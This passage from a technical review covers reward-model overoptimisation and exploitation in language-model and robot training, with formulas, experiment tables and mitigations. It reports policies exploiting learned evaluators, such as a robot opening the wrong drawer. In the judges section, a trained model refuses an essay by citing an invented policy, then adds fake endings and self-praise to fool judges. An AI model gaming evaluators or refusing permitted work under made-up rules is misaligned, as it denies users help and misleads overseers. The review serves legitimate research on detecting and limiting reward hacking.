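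Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). A blog post with the same title, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that the decision may be sensible and that the mistake is to believe the estimate that comes with it.

When the actions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, and are independent of the errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the real share of the apparent gain as

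τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the critic's errors are as large as the true differences between actions (τ = σ), half the predicted gain is real. The highest-scoring of 100 actions then has an expected score 3.55σ above average and an expected true advantage 1.77σ above average. If the errors are twice as large as the true differences, only a fifth of the gain is real. The same fractions apply to advantage weighting. Over a large number of actions with normally distributed advantages and errors, the critic predicts a gain of (τ² + σ²)/β, and the true gain is τ²/β.

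The correction by Oren and colleagues, described earlier, multiplies each estimated advantage by this share. This kind of error is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses theoretical problems for agents that are part of their own environment, describes this as the easiest form to beat, with the advice to "just use Bayes!"

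If all errors were like this, the winner's true value would fall short of its score but would still rise with it, so harder optimisation would do no harm. In the language-model experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true reward eventually fell, so the errors there cannot all have been of this kind.

The errors may differ in size. Suppose a robot has one well-tested action with a true value of 1, which the critic rates exactly, and several untested actions with a true value of 0, whose ratings have errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. With four untested actions, at least one outscores the good action 50% of the time, so picking the highest-rated action yields an average true value of 0.5. With ten, this happens 82% of the time and the average falls to 0.18. With a hundred, the robot almost never picks the good action. Each rating is still unbiased,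 but selection favours the actions whose ratings are least reliable. For a critic trained on fixed recordings, these are the actions that are rare in the data or missing from it.

### Errors with heavy tails

Engineers often limit optimisation by penalising KL divergence from the original policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely if the critic's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

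Their construction leaves the policy almost unchanged, but gives a small probability, c/t, to outcomes that the evaluator overrates by more than *t*. Those outcomes add at least *c* to the average score, however large *t* is. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly (c/t) · log(1/p), where *p* is the original probability of such an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, log(1/p) grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks to zero as *t* increases.

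The table works this out for c = 10, so the average score always rises by about 10 or more:

| Minimum error, t | How often the new policy produces it | KL cost if p = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if p = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the original 99.999% of the time, so its true quality is practically the same. Yet its score has risen by 10 or more, and a KL limit wouldn't detect anything unusual.

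Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for selecting examples by score, which resembles filtering. If the errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, almost all the examples that clear a very high threshold do so because of a huge error. Raising the threshold therefore eventually brings the average true quality of the selected examples back to what it was without selection.

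If error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that error and quality don't seem to be independent in practice. It also isn't enough for errors to average zero at each level of quality, because their size can still depend on quality.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences that the larger reward model scored highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find sequences that exploit the reward model more effectively. The theorem shows only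 that bad policies exist within the KL limit, and ordinary training may not find them.

Heavy tails are less of a concern for a critic that predicts success or failure, if its output must lie between 0 and 1. Clipping an unbounded reward gives similar protection but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would lose its incentive to pursue very large gains and avoid very large losses.

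Advantage weighting can turn normally distributed errors in the estimated advantages into heavy-tailed weights, because the factor exp(error/β) then follows a lognormal distribution. When all actions are equally good, the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−σ²/β²) of the data, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. This fraction is 37% at β = σ but only 1.8% at β = σ/2, so the policy learns mostly from the few examples whose advantages are most overestimated.

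### How far weighted imitation can move a policy

The cap that Peng and colleagues put on the weights also bounds how far the ideal policy can move:

π*(a|s) / μ(a|s) = w(s,a) / Z(s) ≤ w_max / Z(s),

where *w* is the capped weight, w_max is the cap, and Z(s) is the average capped weight in that state. An action with zero probability under μ keeps zero probability. If the weights in a state average at least 1, no action can become more than w_max times as likely as before. With a cap of 20, an action that made up 0.1% of the recordings can reach at most 2%, however badly the critic overrates it.

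In the four-action example at β = 1, a cap of 10 turns the loss of 0.20 into a gain of 0.24, and a cap of 5 raises the gain to 0.41. With a correct critic, the cap of 10 would change nothing, and the cap of 5 would lower the gain from 1.54 to 1.38.

The cap applies to each decision separately, and a robot makes many decisions. If a ruinous action has a 0.1% chance at each step, it occurs in 9.5% of 100-step episodes. At 2% per step, it occurs in 87% of them. Small changes in ordinary actions can accumulate too. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that overweights the cost of insulin. The policy usually gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but its patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. The lower bound that Laidlaw and colleagues derive therefore compares the states and actions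 that the policies visit. They prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee a similar bound in general.

The cap also applies only to the ideal policy π*, while the robot runs a neural network trained to resemble it. Training minimises KL(π*‖π_θ), which measures only how much probability the network gives to the recorded actions. If the network moves 10% of its probability to actions that nobody recorded, the loss rises by −log(0.9), about 0.11, whether those actions are harmless or dangerous. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π_θ‖μ), would be infinite, but weighted imitation never computes it.

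Weighted imitation makes it harder for a policy to reach the critic's worst errors, but repeated training can still take it there. The network may blend two recorded movements into one that nobody made, like the policy that steers into an obstacle in Ki and colleagues' example. It also has to act in states that aren't in the recordings, where the loss doesn't directly constrain it. If the robot keeps practising, its unusual actions enter the data for the next round, and any that the critic overrates get a large weight.

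### Accurate rewards can still produce bad policies

A natural response is to train the evaluator until its error is very small. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when that is enough. They measure a policy's regret, the gap between its true return and the best possible return, scaled so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with low average error on it leads to a low-regret policy.

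If the data give every possible state, action and next state some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret, but the error has to be small compared with the probability of the rarest case. Suppose a chatbot can write harmful answers in an odd style, such as putting a cat emoji in place of every space, and one in a million training examples uses that style. A reward model could be as wrong as possible about those answers and still have an average error of a millionth of the reward's range. A policy that maximises its scores could then give harmful answers in that style all the time.

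Collecting examples of the odd style wouldn't solve the problem if there are many others. With 1,000 separate harmful styles, at least one must make up 0.1% of the data or less. Fluri and colleagues prove that when enough bad policies behave in completely different ways, no data distribution is safe at the chosen error level.

A KL penalty doesn't rule this out either. Under the exponential formula, overrating an answer by about 14β makes it a million times as likely. An error of that size barely changes the average loss if the answer almost never appears in the training comparisons. Fluri and colleagues prove that the standard combination of preference training and a KL penalty is unsafe in their sense if, for every prompt, the original policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability.

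These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model has low error on it, even when no real training run would produce that model. Neural networks often generalise better than the worst case, and Fluri and colleagues describe their results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. The results still show that low average error on the training data is not enough to establish that a reward model is safe to optimise.

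### Mistakes accumulate in long searches

When a critic guides each step of a long answer, its errors have many chances to affect the result. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. A model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the goal is to sample evenly from the strings without a *c*. The critic is exact except that it overrates every partial string ending in *a* by a small factor.

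If that factor is 10%, value-guided sampling chooses the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of the correct 50%. In a string of 100 letters, this adds about two a's, which is hard to notice. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds about 240, nearly five times the standard deviation under correct sampling, so the two sets of strings barely overlap. The search still avoids every c, but it no longer samples from the intended distribution.

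Rohatgi and colleagues correct the drift by letting the search erase tokens as well as add them, with probabilities that depend on the critic's value estimates. If every estimate is within a fixed factor of the true value and a checker scores finished answers exactly, the finished answers converge to the intended distribution, whatever their length. The computation required grows at least as fast as the square of the length.

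Other searches permanently discard the candidates they reject. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses a search that writes several possible next steps, keeps the ones that a process reward model scores highest, and repeats. It calls a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. It assumes that each score is the true value plus a bounded bias and independent normal noise, and that neither the limit on the bias nor the noise grows as the solution gets longer.

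In the simplest case, the search keeps one candidate at a time. Suppose that, without noise, no viable candidate would outscore a non-viable one by more than two standard deviations of the noise. The paper's formula then gives at least a 1.8% chance of choosing a non-viable candidate when four of sixteen are viable, and at least a 20% chance when only one is. The same scoring noise therefore causes many more wrong choices when the model writing the steps is weak and produces few viable candidates. Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but it also adds bad candidates that could score highly by chance.

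The chance of staying on a viable path is at most the product of the chances of surviving each step. At a 2% risk per step, 55% of searches survive 30 steps and 13% survive 100. The risk accumulates because a deeper search makes more irreversible choices. Under these assumptions, the noise itself doesn't grow with depth. Keeping several candidates helps, because the search then loses every viable path only if enough bad candidates outscore all the viable ones at once.

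The definition of viability fits some models better than others. A reasoning model that can correct its own mistakes could recover from many wrong steps, so fewer of its partial solutions would be unviable.

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, chooses the set of candidates with the best worst-case total. It assumes that the reward model makes similar errors on similar partial solutions, and it keeps the *m* candidates that maximise

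(sum of their scores) − B · √(sum of the similarities between all pairs, including each candidate with itself).

The similarity of two candidates runs from 0 to 1, and B is the assumed size of the error. The penalty is 4B for four nearly identical candidates, because one mistake can inflate all their scores together, and 2B for four unrelated ones. The search therefore accepts somewhat lower scores to avoid keeping four versions of the same idea. This protects against shared errors, but the analysis of depth concerns independent noise, so the theory doesn't directly show that the penalty solves the problem that analysis describes.

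A reward model with 1.5 billion parameters guided two small language models on four mathematics benchmarks, with budgets of 16 and 64 candidates. Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17–35% over ordinary guided search, but averaging the relative gains from their table of accuracies gives 3–28%, depending on the model and budget. Much of this gain comes from two competitions with only 30 problems each, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% means about two more correct answers. On the two larger benchmarks, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +4.4 percentage points. The method added less than 1% to the running time.

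### Which errors average away

A critic's random error comes from luck in its training data. Critics trained on independent data make different random errors, so averaging the estimates of 25 critics reduces the typical random error to a fifth. When the actions are equally good, the overestimate of the winning action also falls to a fifth. Trying the winning action again several times also gives an unbiased estimate of its value, because the new outcomes played no part in selecting it.

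Averaging critics doesn't remove systematic bias, because the critics share it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer ones were always better. The model learns to score longer answers higher, even past the point where extra length helps. A hundred reward models trained on similar comparisons could all learn the same rule, and their agreement would make the wrong scores look reliable. Bootstrapping can also turn one overrated action into a systematic bias, as described earlier.

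Optimisation can also make an error more common, whatever caused it. In the earlier calculation with four rounds of best-of-4, the critic didn't change, but its average overestimate on the policy's own actions rose from less than 0.01 to 0.79 as shirt-flinging became common. Averaging the same critic's scores over more of the new policy's actions would only repeat the mistake.

Repeated selection is enough to cause this, even if the policy doesn't understand the critic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats deliberate manipulation of the evaluator as a separate, adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The models in its 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and it warns that the trends it measured may no longer hold once models can.

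## Experiments in which a policy exploited its evaluator

To show that a policy has exploited its evaluator, researchers need a second measure of success that training doesn't use. In a simulator they can read the true positions of objects, and in mathematics they can check the final answer. Open-ended writing has no such check, so experimenters usually use a larger model in place of human judgement. This substitute failed badly in one recent experiment.

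### A large reward model in place of people

The standard design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-N selection or PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

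The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-N: d · (k − m·d)

PPO: d · (k − m·log d),

where *k* and *m* are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = k/(2m) and is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The divergence of best-of-N is only log N − (N − 1)/N, so the decline is slow. If the gold score peaked at N = 33, it would be back at its starting point at about N = 67,000. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

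PPO moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-N did before the gold score peaked, so KL divergence is a poor measure of how hard different methods optimise. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold-score curves looked more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect as stopping PPO early. It didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

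Larger proxies and more training comparisons raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for the effect of more training data, for which the OpenAI team had found no clean formula. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the N that gave the highest gold score. The gain in gold score at that N grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

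This growth is very slow. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises from 2.5 to 3.6, and an equal further rise would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and with that formula an equal further rise would take 150 million. Either way, collecting more comparisons of the same kind is an inefficient way to make a reward model safe to optimise harder.

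Both experiments measure how far a small proxy model departs from a large gold model. If the gold model shares a proxy's mistake, both scores rise when the policy exploits it, and the result is counted as an improvement.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* avoids this problem by taking the ground truth from a simulator. It tests two checks that engineers use to decide whether to trust a reward model: whether the model scores successes higher than failures, and whether the policy's success rate rises during training. A robot learned to act on the wrong object even though both checks passed.

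The main task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The evaluator, Robometer, is a reward model that takes the instruction and eight video frames and outputs a probability of success. The researchers started with a policy trained on demonstrations and used PPO to fine-tune the 252 million parameters that generate its movements, over 40 rounds of 126 episodes each. They counted an episode as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open, and as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot missed that goal and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further.

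Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% intervals of about 3 to 5 points either side:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
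| True task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The learned rewards caused the problem, since the same training with the true reward (last row) hardly changed how often the robot opened the wrong drawer. Over eight runs with each reward, the rate of wrong-drawer failures was 8.3 points higher after training with Robometer than with true completion. The published recipe also ends an episode once Robometer's estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer episodes, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

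Robometer had looked accurate before training because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the only failures counted were those that opened the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, close to chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures had achieved very little and were easy to score low. When the researchers changed the instruction to ask for the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes that opened the middle one (0.75 on average, against 0.60).

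Training made wrong-drawer failures more common even though Robometer scored them slightly lower than successes, with averages of 0.61 and 0.64. Under mild exponential weighting, an outcome becomes more frequent whenever its average score exceeds the average of the outcomes it can replace. The average across all episodes was 0.32, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both replaced episodes in which the robot did little.

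The researchers also tested a second starting policy after every ten rounds. Its success rate rose by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points, and its wrong-drawer failures rose by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8. So training against Robometer had no early period that brought only benefits, and stopping sooner would have reduced both increases.

The researchers tested the explanation harder on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. They predicted the results for three arrangements before training. In the arrangement they had flagged as a problem, stacks of the decoy scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks scored 0.55, and training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements, training eliminated decoy stacks and raised success to 88% and 84%.

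The drawer result also appeared when a real robot arm ran the simulator-trained policies without further training. In 120 trials per condition, the original policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the Robometer-trained policies 24.2% and the policies trained on true completion 10.0%. Their success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, respectively. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer training and true-completion training has a wide 95% interval, from about 4 to 25 points.

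In a more restricted version of the experiment, the researchers froze the movement generator and trained only a selector, which chose among 24 fixed noise inputs for it. In the two GRPO runs on the drawer task, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 and from 0.36 to 0.78, but successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Success fell because the selector concentrated on the highest-scoring inputs, which mostly led to the wrong drawer. With the true reward, the same selector reached 54 and 58 successes.

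### Rising reward with no success at all

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm had to complete an assembly task with a nut. Its only reward came from a general vision-language model, which judged from images whether the task was complete. Over five training runs, this reward rose, but the simulator's success signal showed that the robot never completed the task.

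The vision-language model often labelled the task successful too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut, so a policy can collect the reward without learning the rest of the task. Measuring true success would reveal the failure at once, but the reward curve alone looks like ordinary progress.

### Actions that only the critic rates highly

The evaluators described so far score outcomes. Mark and colleagues tested a Q function, which is a critic in the strict sense. Their own method starts from actions that the policy proposes. For comparison, they replaced that step with the cross-entropy method, a stronger optimiser that starts from random actions. It keeps the few actions that the critic rates highest, fits a bell curve to them, samples new actions from the curve and repeats.

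The experiments tested both versions on simulated kitchen and maze tasks. The critic's predictions disagreed with the actual returns from the start. After training on recordings alone, the robot using the cross-entropy method scored at or near zero on every task, although the critic predicted high returns. On one kitchen task, the critic predicted even higher returns at this stage than it did later, when practice had made the robot much better. The recordings for that task included optimal actions, but the optimiser still found others that the critic scored higher.

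Practice corrected some of these errors, but performance stayed well below that of Mark and colleagues' own method. Starting the optimiser from a pretrained policy's actions closed the gap on some tasks but left it large on others, possibly because a single Gaussian averages distinct good actions.

The critic in these tests predicted a histogram over a fixed range of returns, which limits how large an overestimate can be. When Mark and colleagues used an ordinary regression critic without a fixed range, its overestimates were far larger. It predicted large positive returns, which are impossible in that task because rewards are never above zero. They ran this test on a different kitchen dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

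A bounded range keeps impossible values out of the critic's training targets but doesn't correct its ranking of actions, and the robots that scored near zero had the bounded critic.

### Judges that reason about the answer

Many developers now use a language model as a judge in place of an ordinary reward model, and some let it reason before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges that reason first and judges that don't. Their gold judge was OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then used the smaller models' scores as the only reward when training three language models for up to 1,200 steps.

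Almost every policy eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it. Under the gold judge, the results split. The agreement figures below are on a scale where 100 means identical scoring:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, scores directly | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| The same, with a marking guide for each prompt | 89.7 | Similar exploitation |
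| 4 billion, reasons, never trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Similar exploitation |
| 4 billion, reasons, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8 billion, reasons, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers didn't predict what would happen in training. The marking guide produced the highest agreement in the table but didn't prevent exploitation. Larger direct-scoring judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but no size prevented the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

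The high gold scores in the last two rows do not reflect good answers. The scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from one of these policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found the same trick throughout. For example, when asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It then added text that made the answer appear to have ended, followed by a favourable assessment of its own refusal and an invented policy banning exactly what the user had asked for.

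The gold judge gave such answers high marks, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. GPT-4.1 judges the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, by comparing each answer with one from a baseline model. The Llama model scored 89.6% on that half, just below the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

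A policy trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers did even better, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Its answers added requirements that the user had never stated and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own. Policies built on the two Qwen models did much worse on Arena-Hard, so the result may depend on which tricks a model happens to discover.

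In this experiment the two automatic scores never diverged. The training judge had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and probably copied some of its weaknesses too, which would explain why the same exploit worked on both. Copying can't explain the result with GPT-4.1, which suggests that some weaknesses are common to language models used as judges. GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, and newer judges may be harder to deceive. But adding a second automatic judge isn't enough to make an evaluation independent.

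### Guided search falls behind plain sampling

A policy can exploit an evaluator without further training if a search uses the evaluator's scores to choose what to write next. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this kind of search with sampling many complete solutions, using two 7-billion-parameter language models on school-level problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

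One evaluator was a value model, which is a critic in the strict sense, and the other was a process reward model. The search generated eight candidate steps for each partial solution it had kept, then kept the highest-scoring one-eighth of the candidates. Yu and colleagues then counted the problems for which at least one finished solution had the right answer.

With a single finished solution, guided search was usually well ahead. On the competition problems, plain sampling overtook the value model's search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table gives guided search's lead over plain sampling for one of the language models, in percentage points:

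| Evaluator and number of solutions | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level | Hardest level, left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Yu and colleagues analysed the failed searches by finishing partial solutions many times to see which could still succeed. In 77–89% of the value model's failures, the search had at least one workable partial solution at some step but discarded all of them. Generating more candidates at each step without keeping more of them did not improve the results and sometimes worsened them.

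Wang and colleagues' value-guided search beat majority voting with up to 256 solutions, which seems to contradict these results, but the two experiments measured different things. Yu and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right. This measure rewards variety, and a search that keeps extending a few favoured partial solutions produces less of it. Wang and colleagues needed a single final answer and chose it by a weighted vote. Yu and colleagues' result matters to a team with a reliable answer checker, which can pick the correct solution out of a varied set. Without a checker, having one right answer among 32 is much less useful.

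### What carries over to critics and weighted training

Only two of these evaluators, Mark and colleagues' Q function and Yu and colleagues' value model, were critics in the strict sense. The others scored outcomes, steps or whole answers. The two critics mispredicted what would happen next, and outcomes could reveal those errors. The visual reward models and judges were wrong about whether the outcome was good, and a critic trained on their scores would learn the same errors.

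How far the drawer result applies to a robot therefore depends on where the robot's outcome labels come from. For π*0.6, people recorded whether each episode succeeded, so opening the wrong drawer would count as a failure, and the critic's training data would include direct evidence against it. A system that takes its advantages from a learned progress model, as Chen and colleagues' shirt-folding robot does, is more vulnerable, because an episode that makes visible progress on the wrong object could get large weights throughout. The experiments also kept their visual reward models and judges fixed during policy training, whereas Amin and colleagues retrain the π*0.6 critic on newly labelled episodes in each round.

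Researchers have tested weighted training against a flawed evaluator far less often than PPO or best-of-N. *CriticHack* includes one small test. The researchers had trained the paper's second starting policy for 600 steps on recorded episodes weighted by Robometer's scores, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 1 to 7 out of 32. If the two sets of trials are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The weights came from a reward model's scores rather than from advantages, and the paper reports no control trained without weights.

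Mark and colleagues used a large maze to compare their method with advantage-weighted imitation of recorded actions, and the weighted policy never succeeded. They measured returns but did not check whether the critic overrated the weighted policy's actions, so the policy may have failed simply because it improved too little on the data. None of these experiments used advantage labels.

Stronger indirect evidence suggests that weighting is also vulnerable. Aouad and colleagues repeated their analysis with exponential weights on the 8,192 sampled answers, and the peak gold score grew as slowly with more data as under best-of-N. They calculated the weighted average directly, without training a policy to match it.

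*CriticHack* did a similar calculation for the drawer task. It weighted each of the 512 episodes from the original policy by exp(score/β), choosing β so that Robometer's average score rose as much as it had under PPO. Weighting raised the success rate by 9.7 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points, while PPO raised them by 10.0 and 10.2 points. Weighted imitation of whole episodes trains the policy to match this weighted distribution. Weighting couldn't have introduced a new kind of failure, but it could make this one more frequent because the original policy already opened the wrong drawer in one episode out of seven.

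## Limiting and detecting exploitation of the critic

The easiest safeguard is to optimise less, which takes only a change of settings. A higher temperature, a cap on the weights, fewer rounds of selection and a penalty on KL divergence all limit how far the policy moves towards whatever the critic scores highest. In the earlier examples, a higher temperature or a cap on the weights turned a loss into a gain, and stopping after one round of best-of-4 avoided most of the damage.

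These limits reduce the influence of the critic's accurate estimates as well as its wrong ones, as stopping early would have done in the drawer experiment. The right setting depends on how large the critic's errors are, which a team can't learn from the critic itself.

Capping the learned score doesn't solve this either. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested a version of PPO that holds the learned reward below the level where exploitation had begun in earlier runs. The learned reward stayed near the cap, but the score from a larger "gold" reward model kept changing, so a steady training score doesn't mean the policy has stopped getting worse.

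### Limits on the states a policy reaches

A KL penalty on actions can miss small changes that lead to unusual states, as in the earlier insulin example. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often the new and original policies visit each state and action. This difference has no simple formula, so they train a discriminator network to tell the new policy's experience from the original policy's. They subtract more from the reward in situations that look more typical of the new policy. They alternate between training the discriminator and the policy.

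The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and both limits use χ² divergence.

| Simulated task | Original policy | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
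| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

On the pandemic and insulin tasks, limiting actions prevented the collapse but did not improve on the original policy. Limiting states and actions allowed an improvement, and on the insulin task it came close to training on the true reward (−43.4). However, each figure is for whichever of several penalty strengths scored best on the true reward, and a team that couldn't measure the true reward would have to guess the strength.

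Choosing χ² over KL matters because χ² grows with the probability ratio, while KL grows only with its logarithm. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy produced a one-in-a-billion error 1% of the time with a KL divergence of 0.15. Its χ² divergence is about 0.01 × (0.01/10⁻⁹), or 100,000, which would exceed any reasonable limit.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, limits on states and limits on actions are equivalent, because the text so far is the state. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

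A limit on states fails when the best policy is far from the original. In an invented example, the original policy collects a reward of 10, a good policy collects 20 at a distance of 2, and an exploiting policy collects 100 at a distance of 3. With a penalty of λ per unit of distance, the good policy scores higher than the original only if λ is below 5, and higher than the exploiting policy only if λ is above 80, so no penalty strength selects the good policy.

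Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, did this calculation for trained policies in four grid games. In one game, none of ten runs had a workable λ under any version of the penalty. In another, 40% to 100% of runs did, depending on the version.

### Keeping the policy where the evaluator has data

Dai and colleagues penalise a different kind of distance, from the data that trained the reward model. Their reward model learns from preference comparisons as usual, but also learns to predict the next token of the answers in those comparisons. This gives an estimate of μ(a|s), the probability that token *a* follows text *s* in the reward model's data. The critic then trains towards

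r + γ E[Q(s′,a′)] if μ(a|s) > 0, and Q_min otherwise,

where Q_min is the lowest possible return. A language model gives every token some probability, so in practice "zero" has to mean "below a cut-off". Conservative Q-learning also lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, but it can distort familiar ones. Here, once the policy stays within the data, the familiar tokens have the same values as in ordinary training.

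To test the idea, Dai and colleagues paired answers from different stages of training with the original model's answers to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with the gold model on which answer was better 75.91% of the time when an answer contained only supported tokens, but only 58.10% of the time, not far above chance, when it contained unsupported ones. Answers with unsupported tokens became more common as ordinary training continued.

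They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against reward models of three sizes. With their method, the gold score kept rising and ended higher than with any of the five alternatives. Most of the alternatives eventually led to over-optimisation, including a KL penalty and two methods that combined four reward models.

This method doesn't address mistakes inside the data. A robot that opens the wrong drawer in one episode out of seven will have many recordings of that mistake, so a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't discourage it. Dai and colleagues also warn that the reward model may not score any answer reliably when the prompt is unfamiliar.

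A softer approach is to estimate the critic's uncertainty. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, add ten small components to the output of a value model, each with a fixed random offset that it is trained to cancel. The offsets mostly cancel on text like the training data, but leave a wide spread of estimates elsewhere. The search repeatedly draws a random mixture of the components and keeps the partial solution that scores highest under it, until it has enough.

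The table gives the share of school-level mathematics problems for which at least one finished solution was right:

| Solutions per problem | Plain sampling | Ordinary guided search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

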